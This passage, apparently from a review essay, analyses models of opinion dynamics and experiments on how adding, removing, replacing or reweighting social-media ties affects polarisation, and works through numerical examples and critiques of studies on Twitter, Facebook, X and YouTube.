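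Repulsion models add the possibility that distant views push people away. Jager and Amblard (2005) extended the Deffuant–Weisbuch model with a second threshold, r, which is larger than c. If two people differ by more than r, they move apart:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + μ(xᵢ − xⱼ) and xⱼ ← xⱼ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ), if |xᵢ − xⱼ| > r.

If the gap is between c and r, neither opinion changes. Repulsion would eventually push opinions past any limit, so modellers usually cap them at the ends of the scale. Starnini and colleagues report that Cornacchia and colleagues studied models in which c equals r, so that nobody is ever indifferent, and found that the population can settle only into consensus or two opposed camps.

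Suppose two people hold opinions of −0.4 and 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1, and μ is 0.25. Their opinions are 0.8 apart, and together they contribute 0.32 to polarisation, measured around their own mean. The table shows the effect of one contact, depending on their thresholds.

| Thresholds | Reaction to a gap of 0.8 | New opinions | Polarisation of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, r = 1.5 | Attraction | −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.08 |
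| c = 0.5, r = 1 | Indifference | −0.4 and 0.4 | 0.32 |
| c = 0.3, r = 0.6 | Repulsion | −0.6 and 0.6 | 0.72 |

The same tie can therefore cut the pair's polarisation by three quarters, leave it unchanged or more than double it. Further contact strengthens the effect, so a second meeting would lower polarisation to 0.02 under attraction and raise it to 1.62 under repulsion. Both people move by the same amount in opposite directions, so the mean stays the same and the whole network's polarisation changes by as much as the pair's.

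This is a serious problem for methods that look for the widest disagreement. For example, someone at −0.8 might have three possible contacts. All four people have the thresholds c = 0.6 and r = 1.2, and μ is still 0.25.

| Opinion of the new contact | Gap | Change in polarisation after one contact |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.72 |

Disagreement-seeking, one of the best methods in the Friedkin–Johnsen simulations, would choose the contact at 0.8. This is the only one of the three contacts who makes polarisation worse, as both people end up at the extremes of the scale.

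### Which model the experiments support

Republicans in Bail's experiment behaved as if the liberal bot repelled them, Levy's participants hardly changed their opinions, and Balietti's readers moved towards their opponents' views. A fixed threshold for the distance between opinions explains only part of this. In Balietti's essay experiment, the gap between reader and writer narrowed most when they started 15 to 20 points apart on the 54-point scale. It widened only for pairs who started within 5 points of each other, nearly all of whom were on the same side. Bounded confidence can produce the peak at 15 to 20 points, because people within the threshold move by a share of the gap, so the narrowing grows with distance until the gap exceeds the threshold. But it can't make a gap widen, and repulsion would widen the gaps between distant pairs, not close ones.

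Starnini and colleagues cite this experiment as support for bounded confidence for a different reason: readers who felt closer to the writer were more likely to converge. But closeness here means how readers felt about the writer, not how similar their opinions were. The result fits better with a model in which people tolerate a wider range of views from someone they like.

Laboratory experiments that Starnini and colleagues review give both alternatives only limited support. Chacoma and Zanette (2015) had people state opinions over several rounds and say how confident they were. Most often people kept their opinion, and the next most common response was to compromise. The difference in confidence between the two people, not the difference in opinion, predicted their choice. Takács and colleagues (2016) tested whether a wide gap in opinion or dislike of the source drives people away and found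 no reliable evidence that either does. People moved towards the source more often than away from it. A follow-up by Keijzer and colleagues (2024) found weak evidence of repulsion, but only where strong disagreement and ideological difference occurred together. Both conditions would often hold when Democrats read Republican leaders or Republicans read Democratic ones.

Bail's result could also arise without repulsion as the model defines it. People may think up counterarguments as they read and end up with more reasons for their original view. Mäs and Flache (2013) found that exchanging arguments can polarise people without anyone reacting against others, if people mostly take up arguments for the side they already lean towards. The outcome would still be just as bad for a platform choosing ties.

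The experiments that found no change in opinions are weaker evidence against the Friedkin–Johnsen model than they seem, because the model predicts only a small change for someone who already follows many accounts. If someone follows d accounts of equal weight and adds one more, their opinion in the model moves by 1/(d + 2) of the gap between it and the new account's, as long as nobody else's opinion changes. Saveski's participants followed a median of 439 accounts. If the gap were 3 points on Bail's seven-point scale, someone following that many accounts would move by less than 0.01 points. The standard error for Democrats in Bail's experiment was about 0.03, so the experiment couldn't have detected a change that small.

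The large falls in polarisation that the model predicts come mostly from feedback, because everyone's friends are changing their views too. Experiments on scattered individuals can't test this, because they leave almost all of those people's friends untouched. A test would have to add ties throughout whole communities and compare them with communities left alone. However, if people in the individual experiments shift away from the source even slightly, that contradicts the attraction-only model.

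### Linking only people within range

Rácz and Rigobon suggest a remedy, joining only people close enough to attract each other, but they didn't test it. With this restriction, disagreement-seeking would pick the contact at −0.3 in the example above. The person at −0.8 would move to −0.675 and the contact to −0.425. Polarisation would fall, but the contact would become less moderate.

Such ties could still connect opponents indirectly. Suppose three people hold opinions of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and c is 0.6. The outer two ignore each other, but both listen to the person in the middle. If μ is 0.1 and the middle person interacts with each of them in turn, all three gradually converge on 0. If μ is 0.25, a first contact with the person on the left moves the middle person to −0.125, which is 0.625 from the person on the right and just out of range. The first two then settle at −0.25 and can no longer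 influence the third, who stays at 0.5. Polarisation falls only from 0.5 to 0.375.

Starnini and colleagues describe a similar result from simulations of large populations by Laguna and colleagues (2004). When people adjust their opinions slowly, those with intermediate views keep them long enough to draw in people with more extreme ones. When they adjust quickly, few people stay in the middle and more remain in extreme clusters. A platform using this remedy would therefore have to consider the order and pace of its suggestions as well as which people to connect.

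The remedy also works only if some people already hold views in the middle. If everyone is at −0.8 or 0.8 and c is 0.6, no permitted tie crosses the divide, so the method can do least when opinions are most divided. The platform would also have to know each person's range, which the experiments suggest depends on who is speaking and how the contact comes about. A list of users' opinions doesn't include that information.

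Another option is to try to widen the range by introducing opponents through shared interests, as Balietti and colleagues recommend. In the Brazilian football experiment, supporting the same club made people only slightly more likely to accept a political opponent, but those who did accept might be more open to persuasion than they would be with a stranger. They might also like the new contact less once politics came up, as Balietti's readers did, and unlike those readers, who had no tie to cut, a Twitter user can unfollow the contact the same day.

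## Removing and replacing ties

A platform can also raise the share of someone's contacts who are political opponents by removing like-minded ones. No opponent has to accept a new contact, and nobody has to meet a person they dislike. If someone has nine like-minded contacts and one opponent, 10% of their ties cross the divide. Removing five of the like-minded contacts raises this to 20% (one in five), while adding a second opponent raises it to 18% (two in eleven).

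In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, these two changes affect the person's opinion differently. With ten ties of weight 1, the innate opinion has 1/11 of the total weight. Dropping five ties raises its share to 1/6, while adding a tie lowers it to 1/12. The table gives the expressed opinion of someone whose innate opinion is +1, if nobody else's opinion changes. The last column shows a third option, replacing one ally with one opponent.

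| | Before | Drop 5 allies | Add 1 opponent | Replace 1 ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts on the other side | 10% (1/10) | 20% (1/5) | 18% (2/11) | 20% (2/10) |
| Weight of opposing contacts | 1/11 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/11 |
| Weight of innate opinion | 1/11 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/11 |
| Opinion if allies are at +1 and opponents at −1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Opinion if allies are at +0.2 and opponents at −0.2 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

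If the allies are as extreme as the person, dropping five of them moderates the person exactly as much as adding an opponent. If the allies are moderate, dropping five makes the person more extreme, even though the share of opposing contacts doubles. Those allies were moderating the person's opinion, and without them the innate opinion counts for more. Removing ties can therefore increase the share of contacts from the other side while weakening social influence.

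Removing allies can raise the share of opposing posts a person sees without raising the number. If a person has nine allies and one opponent as contacts, each contact writes ten posts a day, and the person reads them all, dropping five allies raises the opposing share from 10% to 20%, but the person still reads ten opposing posts a day. That number doubles only if the person keeps reading 100 posts a day and the platform shows more posts from the remaining contacts.

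### When cutting a tie helps

Adding a tie never raises the polarisation–disagreement index, so removing one never lowers it. But removing a tie can lower polarisation (P) alone. In the earlier example with innate opinions of 0, 0.4 and 1, P is 0.0654 if person 1 has ties to both of the others. Cutting the tie between persons 1 and 2 lowers P to 0.0622, because that tie was pulling person 2, a moderate, away from the mean.

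The formula that Rácz and Rigobon derive for adding weight to a tie also works for taking weight away. For two people who express different opinions and share a tie of weight 1, it implies that removing the tie lowers P if and only if

−2(yᵢ − yⱼ)/(zᵢ − zⱼ) > q / (1 − r),

where the symbols mean the same as before. The right side is always positive, so the gap between the two people would have to change sign after another round of averaging. In the example, person 1 is below person 2, at 0.350 against 0.375, but another round would put person 1 above, at 0.438 against 0.406. The left side is 2.5 and the right side is 0.58, so cutting the tie helps. If another round would leave the two people in the same order, cutting their tie raises P or leaves it unchanged.

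Ties between allies pass on the other side's influence, so removing them can increase polarisation even as it raises the share of ties that cross between camps. In the two camps of five with two cross ties, removing all 20 ties inside the camps would raise that share from 9% to 100%. But it would also raise polarisation, P, from 3.67 to 6.44, because six of the ten people would have no ties left and would return to their innate opinions. With five cross ties, the same cut would leave P at 1.11, because each person has a direct tie to the other camp.

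Removal can't improve the worst case in this model, because taking weight off a tie can't increase the spectral gap. For instance, thinning each camp in the network with five cross ties to a ring, so that each person is tied to only two allies, would leave P at 1.11 for innate opinions of −1 and +1. But the spectral gap would fall from 2 to 1.38, and an adversary who chose the innate opinions could cause 59% more polarisation than before.

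This conclusion depends on how people react to losing contacts. Rácz and Rigobon mention that the rule about the spectral gap fails for the normalised Laplacian, which measures each tie relative to the total tie weight of the people it joins. It suits people who divide a fixed amount of attention among their contacts. If people always gave half of their attention to their innate opinion, however many contacts they had, thinning the camps to rings would reduce worst-case polarisation by about 8%. Each remaining tie across the divide would get a third of the attention a person gives to contacts, instead of a fifth.

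Rácz and Rigobon allow their planner to add and remove ties, but they only test methods that add them, so their simulations don't show how much removal could contribute. The case for removal is stronger in models with repulsion, because cutting the tie between two people who repel each other stops them from pushing each other further apart. A planner would still need to know which pairs these are, because cutting ties between other pairs would do harm.

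### Replacing recommendations

Many recommendation lists have a fixed number of places, so a new link can enter only if an old one leaves. *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of replacement for videos and news articles. The nodes in its network are items rather than people. Each item is labelled harmful or neutral and links to the same number of recommended items. A viewer moves through the network by clicking on recommendations at random, with links near the top of the list more likely to be chosen.

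An item's segregation score is the expected number of clicks a viewer starting there needs to reach a neutral item. Suppose three harmful videos, A, B and C, have two links each, and viewers are equally likely to click either one. A links to B and C, B links to A and C, and C links to A and a neutral video. Each video's score is 1, for the next click, plus the average score of the two videos it links to, where a neutral video counts as 0. Solving the three equations gives 6 for A and B, and 4 for C.

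| Link replaced with a neutral one | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| From A to B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| From B to C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Fabbri and colleagues choose k replacements to make the worst score as low as possible. In each one, a neutral item takes the exact place of a harmful item in the list of another harmful item. If u is the item whose list changes and v is the item that leaves it, the score of any harmful item h falls by

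fₕᵤzᵥ / (1/p + fᵥᵤ),

where fₕᵤ is the expected number of times a viewer who starts at h visits u before reaching a neutral item, zᵥ is the score of v, and p is the probability of clicking the link. For B in the first replacement above, this is 2 × 6 / (2 + 2), or 3. The best links to replace are therefore on pages that trapped viewers pass through often, and lead to pages that are hard to leave.

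Replacement adds a link that leads out and removes one that leads further in. If A kept both of its links and gained a third, neutral one, the worst score would fall only to 3.9, compared with 3 after the replacement.

The choice of neutral item doesn't affect the scores, so the algorithm picks the most relevant one that isn't already on the list. It must also keep the quality of each list above a threshold, usually 90% of the original. Quality is the sum of the items' relevance scores, each divided by 1 + log₂(1 + rank), so the top places count most. Suppose a list has five videos, each with a relevance of 0.8, and the best neutral video has a relevance of 0.3. Replacing the first video would leave 83% of the original quality, which is below the threshold, while replacing the last would leave just over 90%. The threshold therefore tends to push neutral videos down the list, where fewer people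 click on them.

Finding the best set of k replacements is computationally hard, and so is guaranteeing a result within any fixed multiple of the best one. But finding the best single replacement is feasible, so the algorithm makes k replacements one at a time, choosing the best available each time and then updating the scores.

Fabbri and colleagues tested it on YouTube recommendations among up to 105,143 videos. They counted videos as harmful if the dataset labelled them "alt-right", "alt-lite" or "intellectual dark web". With five recommendations per video, ten replacements cut the worst score by over 40%, but the quality limit prevented further gains after about 30. With ten recommendations per video, 50 replacements cut it by nearly 80%, even though the larger of these networks had more than a million links. On four networks of news articles, where articles from unreliable sources counted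 as harmful, 20 replacements cut the worst score by at least 60%.

They also adapted Haddadan and colleagues' algorithm to replace links instead of adding them. The adapted version did less well on YouTube and had almost no effect on the news articles. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Haddadan and colleagues designed the algorithm to reduce a total over many pages rather than the single worst score.

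Even a large percentage cut can leave a harmful video many clicks from a neutral one. In the large YouTube network with ten recommendations per video, the worst starting point was 718 clicks from a neutral video. A cut of 80% would leave it at about 144, which is still more videos than anyone watches in one sitting. If the chance of leaving were the same at every click, someone who watched 20 videos from there would reach a neutral one about 13% of the time, up from 3%. Haddadan and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how long people browse in their model. The worst score also doesn't account for how many people visit the item, so the algorithm might use its replacements on videos that hardly anyone watches. Fabbri and colleagues found that scores fell for other harmful videos too, and they plan methods that target the total directly.

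The segregation score can fall without increasing contact with the other side. A neutral video is any video outside the harmful categories, so a viewer could move away from far-right videos without hearing a left-wing argument. The test also involved no viewers. The researchers used a model to build the lists from recommendations that others had collected by simulation, and they kept the lists fixed. A working recommender would recalculate its lists and might restore the old links.

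### Paying people to unfollow

*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* provides the strongest evidence that cutting ties can reduce hostility. It reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants. The researchers paid Twitter users to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers. Feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% relative to the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. Participants also engaged with more accurate news and were more satisfied with their feeds.

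A percentage improvement is hard to compare with results in degrees on the feeling thermometer because it depends on the starting point. If the control group rated the other party at 20 degrees, an improvement of 23.5% would be 4.7 degrees. *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?*, an article by one of the researchers, describes the result as 23% less animosity after a month. If animosity meant the distance from 100 degrees, someone at 20 degrees would have 80 degrees of it, and a 23% reduction would be about 18 degrees. The smaller figure seems more plausible. Reranking hostile posts changed feelings by only two points out of 100 in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), and Levy's offers of opposing news changed the gap between the parties by about half a degree, so even 4.7 degrees would be a comparatively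 large effect.

Participants knew which accounts they had unfollowed and could probably guess why, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That is less likely to explain a difference six months later. According to the same article, nearly half of them chose not to refollow the accounts after the study, and those who kept their feeds that way still reported less animosity after 11 months. The 11-month result is weaker evidence than the six-month one if it compares people who kept the change with people who didn't, because participants who had become less hostile, or who had disliked the influencers all along, were presumably the least likely to refollow them.

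The improvement doesn't require more exposure to the other side. Unfollowing an influencer on one's own side raises the share of opposing accounts in a feed, but unfollowing one on the other side lowers it, and neither adds posts from opponents. The Friedkin–Johnsen model can produce a similar effect on opinions. Suppose someone with an innate opinion of 0.2 follows eight accounts at 0.2 and two influencers at 1, who don't follow back. The person expresses an opinion of 0.35, and unfollowing the influencers lowers it to 0.2, although nobody in the feed is ever from the other side. The model doesn't include feelings, but hyperpartisan accounts could affect them in a similar way, by repeatedly showing their followers the worst of the other party.

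### Hiding politicians' posts

If the benefit comes from seeing less of divisive public figures, hiding their posts should help too. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Elite Effect* with an app that displayed participants' Twitter feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. The app hid posts by political elites for one group, and for another it also hid posts that mentioned them. Participants still followed the same accounts, but within the app, hiding the posts was much like cutting ties to those elites.

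Neither version of the app detectably reduced affective polarisation among the 648 people who finished the study, according to the *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*. Compared with the control group, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties was about 0.14 standard deviations larger when the app hid posts by elites (95% interval −0.05 to 0.34) and 0.10 larger when it also hid posts about them (−0.09 to 0.30). One standard deviation was about 30 degrees at the start, so taken at face value these intervals rule out a reduction of more than about 2 degrees in the first group and 3 in the second.

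But the control group and the two treated groups weren't fully comparable. Jaidka and colleagues recruited the control group in an earlier phase, so political events close to the election may have affected the groups differently. The control group also started with a gap of 49 degrees between the parties, against 44 in the treated groups. About half of participants dropped out, at similar rates in all three groups. The study's main positive finding, that people became better at recognising misinformation, has the same weakness. Before the app hid anything, the treated groups already outscored the control group on one of the two tests by about one standard deviation of the control group's scores.

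Left-leaning participants in the control group saw an average of 586 posts a day, compared with 433 when the app hid posts by elites and 350 when it also hid posts about them. The share of posts about politics hardly changed, staying between 6% and 7%. The average political leaning of the posts Democrats saw didn't change significantly, and the changes for Republicans were small. The experiment therefore tests the effect of seeing fewer posts, including fewer political posts from both sides, rather than a more politically mixed feed.

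Besides these flaws, several differences could explain why the unfollowing experiments found an effect and this one didn't. Politicians may do less damage than influencers who make a living from outrage. Many participants also had few such ties to remove, since 72% said they followed none of the right-leaning elites on a short list, and 48% none of the left-leaning ones. And choosing to unfollow an account might change how people think of it, even if they come across its posts again.

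Whether platforms would accept such changes depends partly on how the changes affect engagement. The unfollowing experiments found no reduction. In the app experiment, however, participants liked an average of 83 fewer posts than the control group when the app hid posts by elites, and 175 fewer when it also hid posts about them. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time there, saw fewer advertisements and switched to other platforms. The results may differ because a platform can fill the space left by an unfollowed account with other posts, while software that hides posts only removes them. If so, a platform would lose less engagement by replacing divisive posts than by removing them. However, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found in a separate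 survey experiment that toxic posts also attract attention by making people curious, and milder replacements might not.

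## Changing how much weight each tie carries

A platform can change what people see without changing whom they follow. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that post equally often, and reads only a small part of what they write. If the platform picks posts at random, each account supplies 1% of the feed. If it makes one account's posts five times as likely to appear, that account supplies almost 5%, and each of the others slightly less than 1%. The platform has raised the weight of one tie and lowered the weights of the other 99.

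A platform can reweight ties for all its users at once, without anyone having to accept a stranger or unfollow a friend. This can also push opinions apart, even if the platform is only trying to show people posts they like.

### A platform that avoids disagreement

Chitra and Musco add such a platform to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. They assume that people engage more with posts they agree with, so the platform tries to lower disagreement, D. First, opinions settle under the current weights. The platform then treats those opinions as fixed and picks the weights that minimise D. Opinions settle again under the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

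The total weight of each person's ties must stay the same, because otherwise the platform could eliminate disagreement by cutting every tie. Chitra and Musco also limit the overall change in weights. The square root of the sum of the squared changes can be at most ε times the square root of the sum of the squared original weights.

In the ten-person network with five cross ties, each person has four allies and one opponent, and the camps express opinions of −0.33 and +0.33. Only the cross ties connect people who disagree, so the platform shifts weight from each person's tie with their opponent to their ties with their four allies. It uses up its allowance in the first round, so later rounds change nothing.

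| ε | Weight of each cross tie | Expressed opinions | P | D if opinions stayed fixed | D once opinions settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ±0.33 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | ±0.38 | 1.48 | 1.78 | 2.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | ±0.50 | 2.50 | 1.11 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | ±0.71 | 5.10 | 0.44 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | ±1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With ε at 0.25, disagreement ends up higher than it started. The new weights would halve it if opinions stayed fixed, but the camps now hear less from each other and drift apart. Disagreement falls below its original level only when ε is above 0.375, when the cross ties have lost more than three quarters of their weight.

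If the platform succeeds in reducing disagreement (D) from one round to the next, polarisation (P) must rise by at least as much. Neither step of the cycle can increase unhappiness, which is disagreement plus people's departures from their innate opinions. Unhappiness and the index P + D add up to a constant, so the index can't fall.

Chitra and Musco ran the cycle on the small Twitter and Reddit networks from earlier sections. At ε = 0.5, polarisation grew about 60-fold on Twitter and 700-fold on Reddit. On Reddit, disagreement also rose for every ε below 0.7, as it does in the middle rows of the table.

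The multiples are so large partly because both networks start close to consensus. If they started from the values of P that Rácz and Rigobon report, polarisation would end at about 7% of its maximum on Twitter and 3% on Reddit. An ε of 0.5 is also a substantial change. Chitra and Musco describe an ε of 0.4 as changing 40% of the total weight, but ε isn't a share of that weight. In the ten-person network, an ε of 0.4 moves only 16% of the total weight, though this is four fifths of the weight between the camps.

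In the model's starting point, called "fragile consensus", a few cross ties per person keep polarisation low, but it rises quickly when those ties disappear. Suppose two large camps have innate opinions of −1 and +1, and each person has 20 cross ties. If everyone loses half of those ties, polarisation grows almost fourfold, but the camps' expressed opinions only move from about ±0.02 to ±0.05, a change too small for anyone to notice.

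### A penalty for concentrated changes

Chitra and Musco also propose a remedy: the platform should minimise D plus a penalty of γ times the sum of all squared weights. Squaring penalises a few large weights more than many small ones with the same total, which encourages the platform to spread its changes out. With γ at 0.2, polarisation rose by at most 4% on either network, whatever the value of ε.

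If every tie starts with a weight of 1 and the platform can change only existing ties, the original weights already have the lowest penalty, so the penalty mostly gives the platform a reason to keep them. Disagreement rose by up to 5% with the penalty in place. Chitra and Musco present this as a small drawback for the platform, but a platform that wanted less disagreement would have little reason to reweight ties at all.

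The remedy probably works so well on these networks because people's opinions are close together, which makes disagreement tiny compared with the penalty. In the ten-person network, the remedy fails if the platform can change only existing ties. With γ at 0.2 and ε at 0.5, each cross tie's weight would fall to 0.56 in the first round, 0.10 in the second and 0 in the third, and P would still reach 10.

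However, the limits that Chitra and Musco state would also allow the platform to give weight to pairs with no tie. The penalty would then favour spreading weight across the divide, and the first round would lower P from 1.11 to 0.60. Whether the penalty protects a network can therefore depend on whether the platform may show people posts from accounts they don't follow.

### Rebalancing feeds

A platform could use the same power to bring opinions together. Cinus, Gionis and Bonchi (2023), in *Rebalancing Social Feed to Minimize Polarization and Disagreement*, choose the weights that minimise P + D. Their method is for follows rather than friendships, and changes only the weights of accounts a user already follows. Each user's weights are shares of their feed, so they add up to 1.

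The innate opinion also has a weight of 1, so it counts as much as the whole feed. This avoids a problem in the standard model, where the innate opinions of people with hundreds of contacts barely affect the opinions they express. Suppose someone with an innate opinion of +1 follows nine allies at +0.8 and one opponent at −0.8. With equal shares, the feed averages 0.64 and the person expresses 0.82. If the opponent's share rises from 10% to 30%, the feed averages 0.32 and the person expresses 0.66, as long as nobody else's opinion changes.

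The algorithm starts from the current weights and calculates how a small change in each would affect the index. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the index, sets any negative weights to zero and rescales each user's weights to add up to 1. Platforms that want only a partial change can set the algorithm to blend the result with the original weights. The calculation took about an hour on a network of 2.1 million users and 31 million follows from the photo site Flickr.

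Cinus and colleagues compared their algorithm with three simple rules, each giving more weight to one kind of account: those with neutral views, opposing views or many followers. On a network of retweets about Brexit, the algorithm scored 0.28 for improvement over no intervention, compared with 0.20 for favouring opposing views, 0.19 for neutral views and −0.02 for popular accounts. Favouring popular accounts also helped little on the other networks, and in some cases made the outcome clearly worse.

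The calculation assumes that the average expressed opinion equals the average innate opinion, which is true for mutual ties but not for follows, as the earlier example of a celebrity and followers showed. The algorithm therefore penalises distance from the innate average rather than the expressed one. Some of its improvement could come from shifting everyone's opinions in one direction, which isn't a fall in polarisation. Cinus and colleagues also report that the index is no longer convex when ties are directed, so the algorithm may stop at weights that aren't the best possible.

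Rebalancing can do the most for people who follow both sides, as the typical Twitter user did in the study by Brown and colleagues. It can't add contact with the other side for people who follow only their own, although it can give more weight to the moderates among them.

### Showing people less from their own side

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) tested reweighting by source during the 2020 US presidential election. Facebook randomly selected part of a sample of 23,377 users and cut the content they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. These users then saw more content from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

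*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists this experiment among four large ones on Facebook and Instagram that had no effect on polarisation. The other three restricted reshared posts, removed political advertisements or switched people to a chronological feed.

The null result limits how much influence Facebook can have in an averaging model. Suppose half of someone's feed comes from allies with opinions at +0.6, a quarter from neutral sources at 0 and a quarter from opponents at −0.6. The average opinion in the feed is then 0.15. If the allies' share is cut by a third and the space is split equally between the other two groups, each group supplies a third of the feed and the average falls to 0. In Cinus and colleagues' version of the model, the person's opinion would move by 0.075. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5, that is 0.15 standard deviations,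 which an experiment with 23,377 people should easily detect. If Facebook supplied only a tenth of the social influence on people, the effect would be 0.015 standard deviations, which would be easy to miss.

The change may also have come too late. Most participants had presumably used Facebook for years, and a few months of different ranking may not undo what they had learned or change whom they had befriended.

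### When extra weight becomes a tie

An experiment on X suggests that turning on a feed algorithm can have effects that turning it off doesn't reverse. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active US users in summer 2023. At the time, users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

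Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one that turned the algorithm on for some users of the chronological feed and one that turned it off for some users of the algorithmic feed.

| | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including those who kept their feed | 1,206 | 3,759 |
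| Political attitudes, in standard deviations (positive is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation, in standard deviations | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share following any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

The attitude measure combines questions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. On one question, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

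Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that participants would have seen in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also had about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts. Its posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

The algorithm increased Democrats' contact with the other side, raising the conservative share of political content from 5.4% in their chronological feeds to 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. For Republicans and independents, who form one group in this analysis, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. Yet Democrats' views hardly changed. The shift in attitudes seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, who saw slightly more of what they were already inclined to believe, although the sample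 was too small to test this difference between the groups reliably.

The change in follows may explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect. The algorithm shows users posts by activists they don't follow, which gives weight to a pair with no tie. If a user then follows an activist, the new tie keeps that activist's posts arriving after the user goes back to a chronological feed. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with chronological feeds in which the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher, a rise of 60%.

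The evidence for each step is weaker than for the shift in attitudes. Only 556 of the participants who started on the chronological feed shared their list of follows, so 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten extra people following a conservative account. The 9.0-point rise is larger, but it comes from the small group who ran a browser extension, and its 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the conclusion that its effects last depends on combining results from two sets of people.

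Those people had chosen their original feeds. Participants who started on the chronological feed were older, more likely to be white and college-educated, and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on characteristics like these and still found effects in only one direction. But they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they didn't measure. For example, people who choose a chronological feed may want more control over it and may react differently to the same posts.

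If the explanation is right, it weakens the usual reading of the Facebook results. Switching an algorithm off may have no effect either because the algorithm never mattered or because it has already shaped people's ties.

### Ranking by source and ranking by content

A tie's weight applies to everything an account posts, but in practice platforms rank individual posts, so they can treat two posts by the same person differently. Suppose a user follows two political opponents, a neighbour and a commentator. Each writes 20 posts a day, and the user normally sees half of them. One in ten of the neighbour's posts is hostile, compared with eight in ten of the commentator's.

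| Ranking | Posts seen from the neighbour | Posts seen from the commentator | Hostile posts seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Double the weight of both | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Hide hostile posts | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Double the weight of both and hide hostile posts | 18 | 4 | 0 |

Doubling the weight of a user's ties to opponents doubles both contact with the other side and the hostility the user sees. Hiding hostile posts removes that hostility and shifts weight from the commentator to the neighbour. The Friedkin–Johnsen model can represent this shift in weight but not the difference in tone, because it treats a polite post and an insulting one identically if they express the same opinion.

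*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science*, reports the reranking experiment mentioned in the section on removing ties. The researchers ranked posts on X by content in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each participant's algorithmic feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

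The experiment lasted ten days and left feeds unchanged for the first three. The extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted more of them for another. Each group had its own control group. Among the 1,256 people who finished, those shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those shown more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group did (0.17 to 4.79).

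The intervals only just exclude zero, but the two results have opposite signs, as we would expect if hostile posts are the cause. Questions that appeared in the feed during the experiment gave similar results. People were also less angry and sad while reading a feed with fewer hostile posts, though Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions afterwards. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought were expected, since 74% said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X.

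The extra hostile posts agreed with the participant's own politics, so a Democrat might see more posts attacking Republicans. Participants therefore came to feel worse about the other party without having more contact with it. Hostility from people's own side seems to be enough to cause this, which could also explain why paying people to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers helped.

Stray and colleagues tested content-based ranking for longer and on more platforms. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five new rankings of their desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the new rankings reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Part of this reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so their ratings of the other party rose by less than the full 1.5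 degrees.

Only two of the five rankings had a significant effect individually. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and moved down insults and moral outrage. A ranking that only moved up the constructive posts had no significant effect, although the difference between it and the first ranking could be due to chance. The other ranking with a significant effect inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum. This changes the sources people see, so it is more like Levy's offers of opposing news than like hiding hostile posts.

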